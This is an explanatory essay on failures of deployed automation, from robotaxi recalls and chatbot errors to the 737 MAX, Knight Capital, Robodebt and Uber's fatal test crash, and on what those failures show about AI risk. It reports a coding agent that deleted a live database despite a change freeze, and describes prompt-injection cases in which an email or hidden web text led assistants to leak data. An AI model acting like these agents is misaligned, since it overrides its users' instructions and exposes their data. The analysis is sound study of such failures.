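# Failures of deployed automation, from self-driving car accidents to chatbot outages, as evidence about AI risk

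## What counts as a failure, and when a failure is evidence of something larger

Deployed automation is software that does a job in ordinary use with little or no human help at each step. Such systems now drive taxis, answer customers' questions, write code and operate live computer systems. Regulators, courts and companies have documented many of their failures. There is a long-running argument about whether these failures are a sign that more capable AI will cause far worse accidents, or that people will lose control of it.

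Three cases illustrate the range of failures. On 18 May 2026, seven of Waymo's driverless taxis drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved passenger that customers could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline had no such rule, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded the passenger damages in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In June 2025, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT returned errors for hours after a routine update cut many of its servers off from the network.

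### Four kinds of failure

The Air Canada case is a wrong output. The software only gave false information, and the harm occurred because a person believed it and bought tickets. The Waymo case is a wrong action, because the cars entered the closed lanes without anyone having to accept a recommendation. The ChatGPT case is an outage, a period in which a service is unavailable or returns errors. How much an outage matters depends on what people were using the service for and whether they had an alternative. An outage can occur without involving the AI model. The June 2025 outage was caused by a fault in the servers' networking, so it is not evidence about whether the model's answers were right.

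Failed human supervision is another kind of failure. Many automated systems have a person whose job is to catch their mistakes, and supervision fails when that person does not notice a mistake, notices too late, or notices and defers to the machine. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and miss its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two forms of it, in which users overlook problems that the system fails to flag or follow its wrong advice. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. The experiment shows what makes supervision worse, but not how often drivers or doctors miss errors.

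A single event can belong under several of these headings. If a car steers itself into a parked lorry while its driver looks at a phone, the car has taken a wrong action and the driver has failed to supervise it. Recording the crash under only one heading usually benefits whoever is responsible for the other failure.

### Who is supposed to be in charge

Whether a human supervisor was part of the design is not always obvious from the outside, and driving has the clearest vocabulary for it. SAE, the American engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which obliges companies to report certain crashes, takes its definitions from those levels:

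- At Level 1 the system can help with steering or with braking and accelerating, but not both at once. At Level 2 it can do both at once. In either case the human driver must stay fully and continuously engaged.
- At Level 3 the system does all of the driving in some circumstances, and a human must be ready to take back control when it asks.
- At Level 4 it does all of the driving in certain circumstances, with no human standing by to take over. At Level 5 there is no such restriction of circumstances.

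Driver assistance covers Levels 1 and 2, where a system helps to drive while a human keeps watching the road. The more capable Level 2 systems, which matter most for the accident record, steer and brake together. Under the SAE (2022) chart, the person in the driver's seat is still driving even with both feet off the pedals and not steering. An automated driving system does all the driving within stated limits. NHTSA applies the term from Level 3 upwards, although Level 3 is an awkward case because a human must still take over on request. Driverless taxis are Level 4 and need no human driver within their limits. They may still have remote assistance, which means staff in another place who answer the car's queries or guide it when it is stuck.

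The same crash can raise different questions depending on the level of automation. If a Level 2 car hits a barrier, investigators have to ask why the system misjudged the road and why the driver did not correct it. An empty Level 4 taxi has no driver to correct it, so investigators look at the software, the limits the company set and the remote staff.

Software has a similar division between chatbots, which produce text, and AI agents, which are language models given tools to take actions such as running code, sending email or using websites. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how scaffolding, the ordinary code around the model, combines the user's request with the developer's standing instructions and passes them to the model. The scaffolding then turns the model's output into a command for a tool, and the tool's response can become input for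 the model's next step. A mistaken sentence about deleting a database is harmless in a chat window, but scaffolding can turn it into a command that deletes the database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists such a case from July 2025, in which a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

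### Harm, luck and hidden faults

An incident is an event in which an automated system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda (2024) make the same distinction in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Their definition of harm covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property (including financial loss), communities or the environment. They class near misses as "hazards", along with circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so.

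The definitions may seem to classify the opening cases backwards. The Air Canada passenger lost money, and the tribunal put the damages at 650.88 Canadian dollars, so that was an incident. Cars travelling at speed through a freeway construction zone could have killed someone, but Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries, so those events were near misses. The classification depends on the outcome, which is partly luck, so anyone who collects only incidents will miss some of the most dangerous behaviour on record.

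Demonstrations need their own category. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. Kumar and colleagues code this as a demonstrated capability, because there is no documented harm to a customer, and they keep such records apart from realised harm like the lost database. A demonstration proves that a failure is possible under the researchers' conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in use.

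Each event has a failure mode, a distinct way in which the system went wrong, and events that look identical can have different ones. According to the Waymo filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Better recognition of cones would fix the first fault but not the second. The failure mode is also only part of the explanation. Ezell and colleagues trace an agent's failure to an error in how the agent read or decided something, then to the circumstances that brought the error on and the training or design choices that left the agent open to it. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the causes include both the page and the developer's failure to filter what the agent takes in.

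A latent failure is a fault in design, code or procedure that goes unnoticed until conditions expose it, and the ChatGPT outage is a clear example. According to OpenAI, a scheduled daily update restarted a program that manages network connections on its servers. That program then conflicted with another networking program on the same machines, and the affected servers lost all their network routes. Engineers found that they had no emergency tool for restoring the connections quickly, which was a second latent failure. At the peak, about 35 per cent of ChatGPT requests failed, as did about 25 per cent of requests from other companies' software. When one fault disables several supposedly separate systems at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

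None of this yields a failure rate. Calculating one requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as miles driven, hours of service or conversations held. If one fleet has 30 crashes in ten million miles and another has 10 crashes in one million, the first has more crashes but a lower rate, 3 per million miles against 10. NHTSA warns that its published crash counts can be misread in this way on the page for its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and NHTSA has not adjusted the counts for either. Interpreting a rate also requires a benchmark, which for automated driving is normally the rate at which human drivers fail in comparable conditions.

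### Two questions that people run together

The reliability question is whether today's systems are reliable enough for the ways people now use them. It has to be asked of a particular product in a particular job, because the answer can differ between jobs. A chatbot that gets one answer in fifty wrong may be acceptable for suggesting recipes but not for setting drug doses. Answering the question mostly requires knowing how much the system is used, how severe its failures are, and a benchmark failure rate for comparison.

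The extrapolation question is whether failures of today's systems are evidence about catastrophic accidents with more capable systems, or about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. No exposure data exist for those systems because they have not been built yet. Extrapolating from today's failures therefore requires a reason to think that the same problem will still be present, and matter more, in more capable systems.

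How well a system performs is a separate question from what its failures show about AI in general. A robotaxi fleet might be much safer than human drivers while its rare failures reveal something worrying about machine learning. A customer-service bot might be hopeless for reasons that no later system will share. In a 2023 essay, the engineer Missy Cummings drew lessons for AI in general from self-driving cars, and with any such argument it helps to ask which of the two questions the lessons are meant to answer. Whether a failure leads to political action is a third question. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that might prompt action against greater risks. An event can prompt action even if it is poor evidence of those risks, and good evidence can fail to prompt any.

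### How far an event should move anyone

To judge whether a failure supports a worry about AI, one has to ask how probable the failure was under each competing view. This follows from the central idea of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. People often ask only whether a failure is "consistent with" the worry, which is too weak a test because nearly every failure is consistent with nearly every view.

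Let H1 and H2 be two rival hypotheses and E the event. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of H1 after the event as P(E | H1) × P(H1) / P(E), where P(E | H1) means the probability of E if H1 is true. The expression for H2 has the same form. Divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = ( P(H1) / P(H2) ) × ( P(E | H1) / P(E | H2) )

The posterior odds, which are the odds after seeing the evidence, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* describes this ratio as how well one hypothesis predicted the evidence compared with the other. If both predicted it equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however shocking the event.

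The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, to H1, the hypothesis that advanced AI will cause catastrophes, and the remaining 90 per cent to H2, the hypothesis that it will not. Then a company recalls its robotaxis. Large fleets on public roads will sooner or later have a safety defect under either hypothesis, so suppose the recall has probability 0.97 under H1 and 0.95 under H2. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, which raises the probability of H1 from 10 per cent to about 10.2. A different event, with probability 0.30 under H1 and 0.10 under H2, has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would change the original odds to 3 to 9 and raise the probability of H1 to 25 per cent. It would take 53 recalls to have the same effect, and only if each were independent of the others given either hypothesis, which recalls of the same software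 by the same company are not.

If a recall was almost certain under both hypotheses, not seeing one would be more informative than seeing one. With the same invented figures, the probability of no recall is 0.03 under H1 and 0.05 under H2, a ratio of 0.6, so the absence of a recall would lower the probability of H1 to about 6 per cent.

The same event can be strong evidence when the hypotheses are different. If one hypothesis is that a company's software handles closed freeway lanes badly and the other is that it handles them well, seven incursions in one day might have probability 0.60 under the first and 0.02 under the second (these figures are again invented), which gives a likelihood ratio of 30. A failure can therefore nearly settle the reliability question while providing very little evidence on the extrapolation question.

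The weak point is the source of the probabilities. One can estimate the probability of a crash from miles driven, but there are no frequency data for catastrophes from future systems, so two careful people may assign quite different probabilities to the same event. They may also disagree about how to describe it. "A robotaxi recall" is likely on any view, but a description that includes how the robotaxi failed might not be. Writing the probabilities down does not end such a disagreement, but it does show which one is in dispute.

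Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. Official investigations and well-documented case reports establish that a failure mode exists and how it came about, especially when investigators can see activity logs that public reports leave out. Outage records do the same for hidden dependencies between services. Crash statistics can give failure rates when exposure is known. Incident databases show the variety of things that go wrong, but they cannot give rates. Kumar and colleagues warn against inferring failure rates from their 487 records, since nobody knows how many agent runs passed without trouble. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as the effort of correcting a machine, but with some loss of realism. Surveys record what people believe about a risk, and accident theory offers reasons to expect that a mechanism found in one system will turn up in another.

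## Accident theory and three failures of older automation

Accident theorists developed their ideas mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, by studying nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft. If they are right, some failures come from how the parts of a system fit together and how people work with it, whatever the parts are made of. Three cases that officials investigated in depth, none of which involved machine learning, provide a test of these theories. A flight-control program helped bring down two airliners, a trading program lost its owner over 460 million dollars in under an hour, and an Australian government program demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people based on a faulty calculation.

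### Accidents that no single fault explains

The sociologist Charles Perrow began his theory of accidents with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed, because the light tracked only the electrical command to close it. Other readings made the reactor look too full of water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted, although none of these faults would have wrecked a reactor alone.

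Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) traced such accidents to two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that the people in charge cannot see or cannot understand in time. It calls a system tightly coupled when each part depends closely on many others, so that a change in one quickly affects the rest. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture does not shut down the chemistry department. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, which Perrow thought was the dangerous combination.

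Perrow argues that some accidents cannot be designed out because a complex system has too many possible combinations of small faults for designers to list. Eventually a combination occurs that nobody prepared for, and tight coupling leaves the operators too little time to work out what has happened. Adding safeguards creates more possible combinations, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the others. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

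Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage such a system well. Its complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, but its tight coupling requires strict central control so that everyone responds at once and in the same way. He concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent, and compared them to death, which is normal although each person dies only once.

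The theory covers only some accidents in complicated machines. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, Perrow distinguished system accidents from component-failure accidents by whether the designers had anticipated how the failures would interact. If a pump breaks and causes the damage engineers expected from a broken pump, the accident is not a normal accident in his sense, even if it kills many people.

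### The reply from organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others answered Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous work with few disasters. These included two American aircraft carriers and the US air traffic control system. They reported that leaders gave safety the same priority as performance, staff learned from both small mishaps and imagined ones, and more than one person carried out important checks. The organisations also seemed to combine central control with local judgement, which Perrow had thought impossible. For example, the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can call off a landing, even though the ship has a strict chain of command.

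Dulac and colleagues argued that the high-reliability researchers had studied systems that were not especially accident-prone under Perrow's theory. Air traffic control is safe, they wrote, because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. The sailor on deck only has to decide whether to call off the landing, and calling it off is nearly always safe. Duplication also gives little protection against a common-cause failure, as when mechanics left the same seal off all three engines of an airliner that flew out of Miami.

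A more basic limit on the carriers' lessons is that AI developers understand their technology less well than carrier crews do. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", whereas nobody can yet trace in full why a large neural network produces a given output. The crews' habits may still be worth copying, but their success on carriers does not show that they are enough for AI.

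Dulac and colleagues criticize Perrow just as harshly, and with a stronger argument. He treated extra safeguards as the only way to make a system safer, but engineers can also reduce complexity by removing a hazard, simplifying a design or separating parts that do not need to be connected. They can also limit damage without foreseeing its cause. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship can sink. If that is right, the accidents are not inevitable. They result from a preference for tightly coupled designs, which people often choose because they do more or cost less. Leveson was promoting her own theory in this paper, but the lifeboat point does not depend on it.

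### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined automated plants from the operator's point of view. She wrote that designers automate partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, which cause trouble in the finished plant. They also automate only the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

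Taking over from a machine requires physical skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. Operators are also most likely to have to take over when something unusual is happening, so they need above-average skill at a time when theirs may well be below average.

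People also find it hard to recall knowledge they seldom use, and they do not properly learn how a process behaves until they have tried to control it and seen the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants in her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has only been watching for hours and must suddenly act has no time for such preparation.

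Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even well-motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Companies also often install a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and uses more information, so nobody can check those decisions as they are made. Bainbridge called the supervisor's job impossible in these conditions.

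The final irony in her paper is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they so rarely give operators any practice. She suggested a period of manual control in each shift, or time in a simulator, and automatic shutdown where stopping is cheap and easy. She also wanted machines to fail obviously, since good automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. She thought failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. Like Perrow, she thought engineers should not build a process if they could not provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

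Bainbridge reasoned mostly from other people's studies of process control, and she did not measure how often her ironies cause accidents. Her paper also did not settle whether the ironies would persist in later technology, so *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where they had. Experimenters can still test her specific prediction that people take over less well when the automation has needed less help from them.

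### Faults that wait, and control that fails

James Reason, another British psychologist, looked for the causes of accidents beyond the control room. In *Human Error* (1990) he separated active failures, which are mistakes by people such as pilots and operators that take effect almost immediately, from latent failures, which he traced to designers and managers. He later pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If three checks each independently miss one error in a hundred, only one error in a million gets past all three. If all three rely on the same mistaken document, as many as one in a hundred can get past.

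If Reason is right, investigators can expect to find conditions that existed long before the accident, and often smaller mishaps that gave some warning of it. Punishing the last person to make a mistake would do little good, because someone else working under the same conditions will make a similar one.

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that searching for failures is too narrow. The paper she wrote with Dulac and Marais gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, as an example. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, they sent spurious signals. The software registered these as a landing and shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs worked and the software followed its instructions, but the designers had not allowed for how the two would interact.

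Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A pilot, program, manager or regulator controls something by giving it instructions, getting information back, and relying on a picture of its current state. Accidents happen when that picture is wrong, or when an instruction is missing, mistimed or unsafe. The theory implies that some accidents will happen without any part breaking, and that more reliable parts will not prevent them. It also implies that investigators should look for places where information about a problem existed but did not reach anyone able and willing to act on it.

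### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was less stable than earlier 737s in some situations because its engines were larger. Boeing added a program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down when the aircraft was pitched too high and might stall. MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The program used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, to detect the danger. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains. If that sensor wrongly gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could pull it up again, but while the false reading continued, MCAS kept pushing it back down unless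 they knew how to disable the program. In March 2016 Boeing had also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and allowed it to act at lower speeds.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing another 157, for a total of 346. According to the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), Ethiopian investigators preliminarily found that faulty data from one sensor had again set off MCAS.

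Between the crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated in an analysis dated 3 December 2018 that MCAS, if left unfixed, would cause more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths. The analysts assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft, with a lifetime of about 30 years, and that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond properly when MCAS misfired. The FAA had already reminded pilots of the procedure to follow, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair expected by July 2019.

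The second crash came 97 days after the date on the analysis, when Boeing had delivered 387 of the aircraft. If 15 crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, a fleet of 387 has about a 1 per cent chance of a crash in 97 days. If half of all pilots would fail to respond in time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance rises to about 40 per cent. The crash therefore favours the more pessimistic assumption by a likelihood ratio of roughly 40. This calculation is rough, and faulty sensors may have been more common than the analysts thought, but the official estimate looks much too low.

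Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond in time. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a misfiring MCAS in a simulator, where FAA guidance allowed four, and judged the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew were the last safeguard against a program they had not heard of.

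Bainbridge's argument explains part of this, because Boeing had automated the ordinary correction and left pilots to handle the rare failure at short notice, amid several other warnings. But the pilots also lacked information, and better information would have made their job easier without changing the amount of automation. The evidence does not show that their skills had faded.

The MCAS case is poor support for Perrow's theory, although disasters of this kind are usually the ones that bring up his name. Boeing had recognized that a sensor could supply false data, but chose on "engineering judgment" to leave that possibility out of its failure analysis. By Perrow's own test, that looks closer to a component-failure accident than to a system accident. Boeing had also built a simpler version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which took readings from at least two sensors, acted only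 once per activation and gave way when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The accident was not inevitable, because Boeing could have avoided it by copying that earlier design.

Leveson's account fits best. Courthouse News reported that FAA staff who took part in test flights knew that MCAS had become stronger, but that certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the Department of Transportation's inspector general they had not known. The engineers and training officials were therefore controlling an aircraft based on an outdated picture of it. This system of control could fail without anyone breaking a rule. In a later audit, which HSToday summarised, the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process and that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

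Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be cautious about its judgements of motive, but the details of the sensor, the redesign and the simulator test come largely from Boeing's own papers and from accident investigators.

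### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the disaster of 1 August 2012 to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

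Knight retired the old code, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked, since nobody was using it. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, and reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old on all eight servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

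When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it. It responded to 212 small customer orders by sending millions of orders to the market, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over 460 million dollars.

Its staff then reasonably suspected the new code, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse, because all eight servers now had the old code with the setting still switched on.

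This is very close to what Perrow described. The retired code, the moved counter, the reused setting and the missed server were each harmless alone, and it is unlikely that anyone had foreseen the combination. The program acted too fast for people to understand it, and their attempted repair spread the fault. Bainbridge's point about speed also applies, because no human supervisor could have kept up. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk fell behind when trading was heavy, and it relied on a person to watch a screen and remember the limits, which the screen did not display. Knight needed an automatic stop on this program and did not have one.

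The case does not support Perrow's claim that such accidents cannot be prevented. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented this one. As Reason would expect, there were also warnings. From about 8 o'clock that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the program and the words "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also lost nearly 7.5 million dollars in October 2011, when one of its trading desks went on using test data after a drill. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other programs could send mistaken orders.

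The SEC's account needs to be read with some care. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to pay 12 million dollars in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on access to markets. The rule requires brokers to have adequate controls, so the SEC was bound to look for missing ones. The decisive check is also much easier to identify afterwards. A firm of Knight's size must have had many other oversights on 31 July 2012, and nothing distinguished the missed server from them.

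### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, which began in 2015 and moved to an automated online system in 2016. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023. The government's software worked as officials intended, but their plan was unlawful.

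Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for the whole year. The scheme divided the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had reported. If the result was higher than the person had declared, it treated the difference as a sign of overpayment. This works for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits do not have one. For example, a woman might claim benefits for 13 fortnights while she has no work, then earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the other 13. If her employer reports 26,000 dollars against the full year, averaging gives 1,000 dollars for every fortnight. She then appears to have earned money while she was out of work, and to owe back benefits that she was entitled to.

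Officials had compared these records for years and had sometimes used averaging, but a staff member usually looked at the mismatch first and could ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt removed most of that work. The system sent people a letter and left it to them to prove what they had earned, sometimes several years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the evidence, it used the average. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

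An average did not prove what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not legally establish a debt. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the proposal did not fit the legislation. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled against debts based on averaging, but the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at 1.76 billion Australian dollars or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

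Perrow's theory explains little about this case. The calculation was simple enough to do on paper, and the scheme ran for years, so people had time to understand it. The system was loosely coupled and its rule was plain, but it still did enormous harm because it applied that rule to everybody. An official averaging incomes one person at a time might have become uneasy about the results, whereas the program repeated the mistake in every similar case.

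One of Bainbridge's observations does apply. She noted that designers leave people the tasks they cannot automate. Here the difficult task was finding out what somebody had really earned, and the government moved it from officials to the people who supposedly owed the debts. They had less power than the officials to obtain payslips, and much more to lose.

The unlawful rule was a latent failure in Reason's sense because it was there from the start, but the term suggests that nobody noticed it, when lawyers, tribunal members and thousands of recipients noticed and complained. Leveson's account is more useful because it directs attention to what happened to those complaints. Removing the human check took away a safeguard against individual errors. It also took away staff who would have seen the same wrong answer again and again, and might have reported it. That left the courts, the tribunal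 and the public as sources of information, and senior officials could ignore all three for a long time.

Even so, officials and ministers chose Robodebt's rule and defended it after they had reason to know better, so the failure was not mainly one of software. They could have applied the same rule with clerks and typewriters, although that would have been slower and more people would have had to go along with it.

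### What would count against these theories

Leveson's account does well in two of the three cases, but we should be suspicious of this because almost any accident can be described as a failure to maintain adequate control. Her approach is better understood as a method for finding problems, and a fair test would be whether engineers who use it before an accident find dangers that other engineers miss. Past accidents can't provide that test because we already know how they ended.

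Reason's theory has a similar weakness. Investigators who look for latent failures after a disaster always find some, since every large organisation has old code, missing procedures and unread emails. To show that these failures cause accidents, researchers would have to look equally hard at firms that had no accident and find fewer failures there. The SEC had no reason to study brokers whose forgotten code was never reactivated.

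Perrow's theory is hard to test, partly because no agreed scale exists for complexity or coupling. Analysts can easily end up deciding how tightly coupled a system was after learning whether it failed. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) concluded that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger had borne out Perrow's warnings "perfectly". When air traffic control turned out to be safe, Dulac and colleagues could reply that it was loosely coupled. Both judgements may be correct, but if disasters count as evidence for the theory and safe systems never count against it, little could show that it is wrong. Perrow also refuses to say how often normal accidents happen, so even a long period without one would not contradict the theory.

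A stronger version of the theory is false if Perrow classified aircraft correctly. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work on patient safety, says that a major accident in a complex and tightly coupled system becomes more probable over time, whatever steps people take. Perrow counted aircraft among these systems, but airline flying became far safer in the decades after he wrote. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the two MAX crashes extraordinary for that reason.

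High-reliability theory has the opposite problem, because its researchers chose which organisations to study by their results. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues point out that nearly any dangerous business still open would qualify. An organisation that did have a catastrophe would drop out of the category, so it would not count against the theory.

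Bainbridge's theory is the most falsifiable of these. An important part of it would be wrong if pilots or plant operators took over just as well after years of watching as after years of practice. It is also the only one that predicts a trend as a system improves: the less often the system needs human help, the worse that help is likely to be. A company cannot refute this by pointing to a falling number of failures, because Bainbridge expected the trouble to arise as failures became rarer.

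## What investigators found in self-driving car accidents

A crash count records that a car hit something, and perhaps where and how fast. Investigators use the car's logs, along with video and interviews, to work out why, and the cause often determines what sort of repair could help. They can also examine near misses, which crash counts omit.

Two federal agencies do most of the investigating in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, which it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for safety defects and can order a company to recall its vehicles. In a software recall, the company usually updates the vehicles over a mobile connection and writes a public report on the defect.

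### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

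| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour (mph). |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected her too. The software labelled her "other" and predicted no movement. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label changed several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The label changed to "bicycle". |
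| 1.5 | The label went back to "other", and the software planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The label returned to "bicycle", now in the car's path. The software began a one-second delay before any braking. |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow. |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its radar had first detected her from about 110 metres away, roughly four times the distance a car needs for a hard stop from that speed. The problem was in the software, which predicted an object's path partly from its past movement but discarded that history whenever it changed the object's label. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, yet after each change the software treated her as newly detected. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk.

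Uber had added the one-second delay because the system raised false alarms, and braking hard for no reason can cause a crash. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car only slowed gradually. A rough calculation suggests that braking hard starting 1.2 seconds before the collision would have cut the speed at impact to less than 20 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

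The design therefore relied on the operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme. She had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but also called such distraction a typical effect of automation. It criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing little to supervise its operators, and blamed both failings on a weak safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one. Its cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Reason would have expected another operator in her seat to become distracted eventually.

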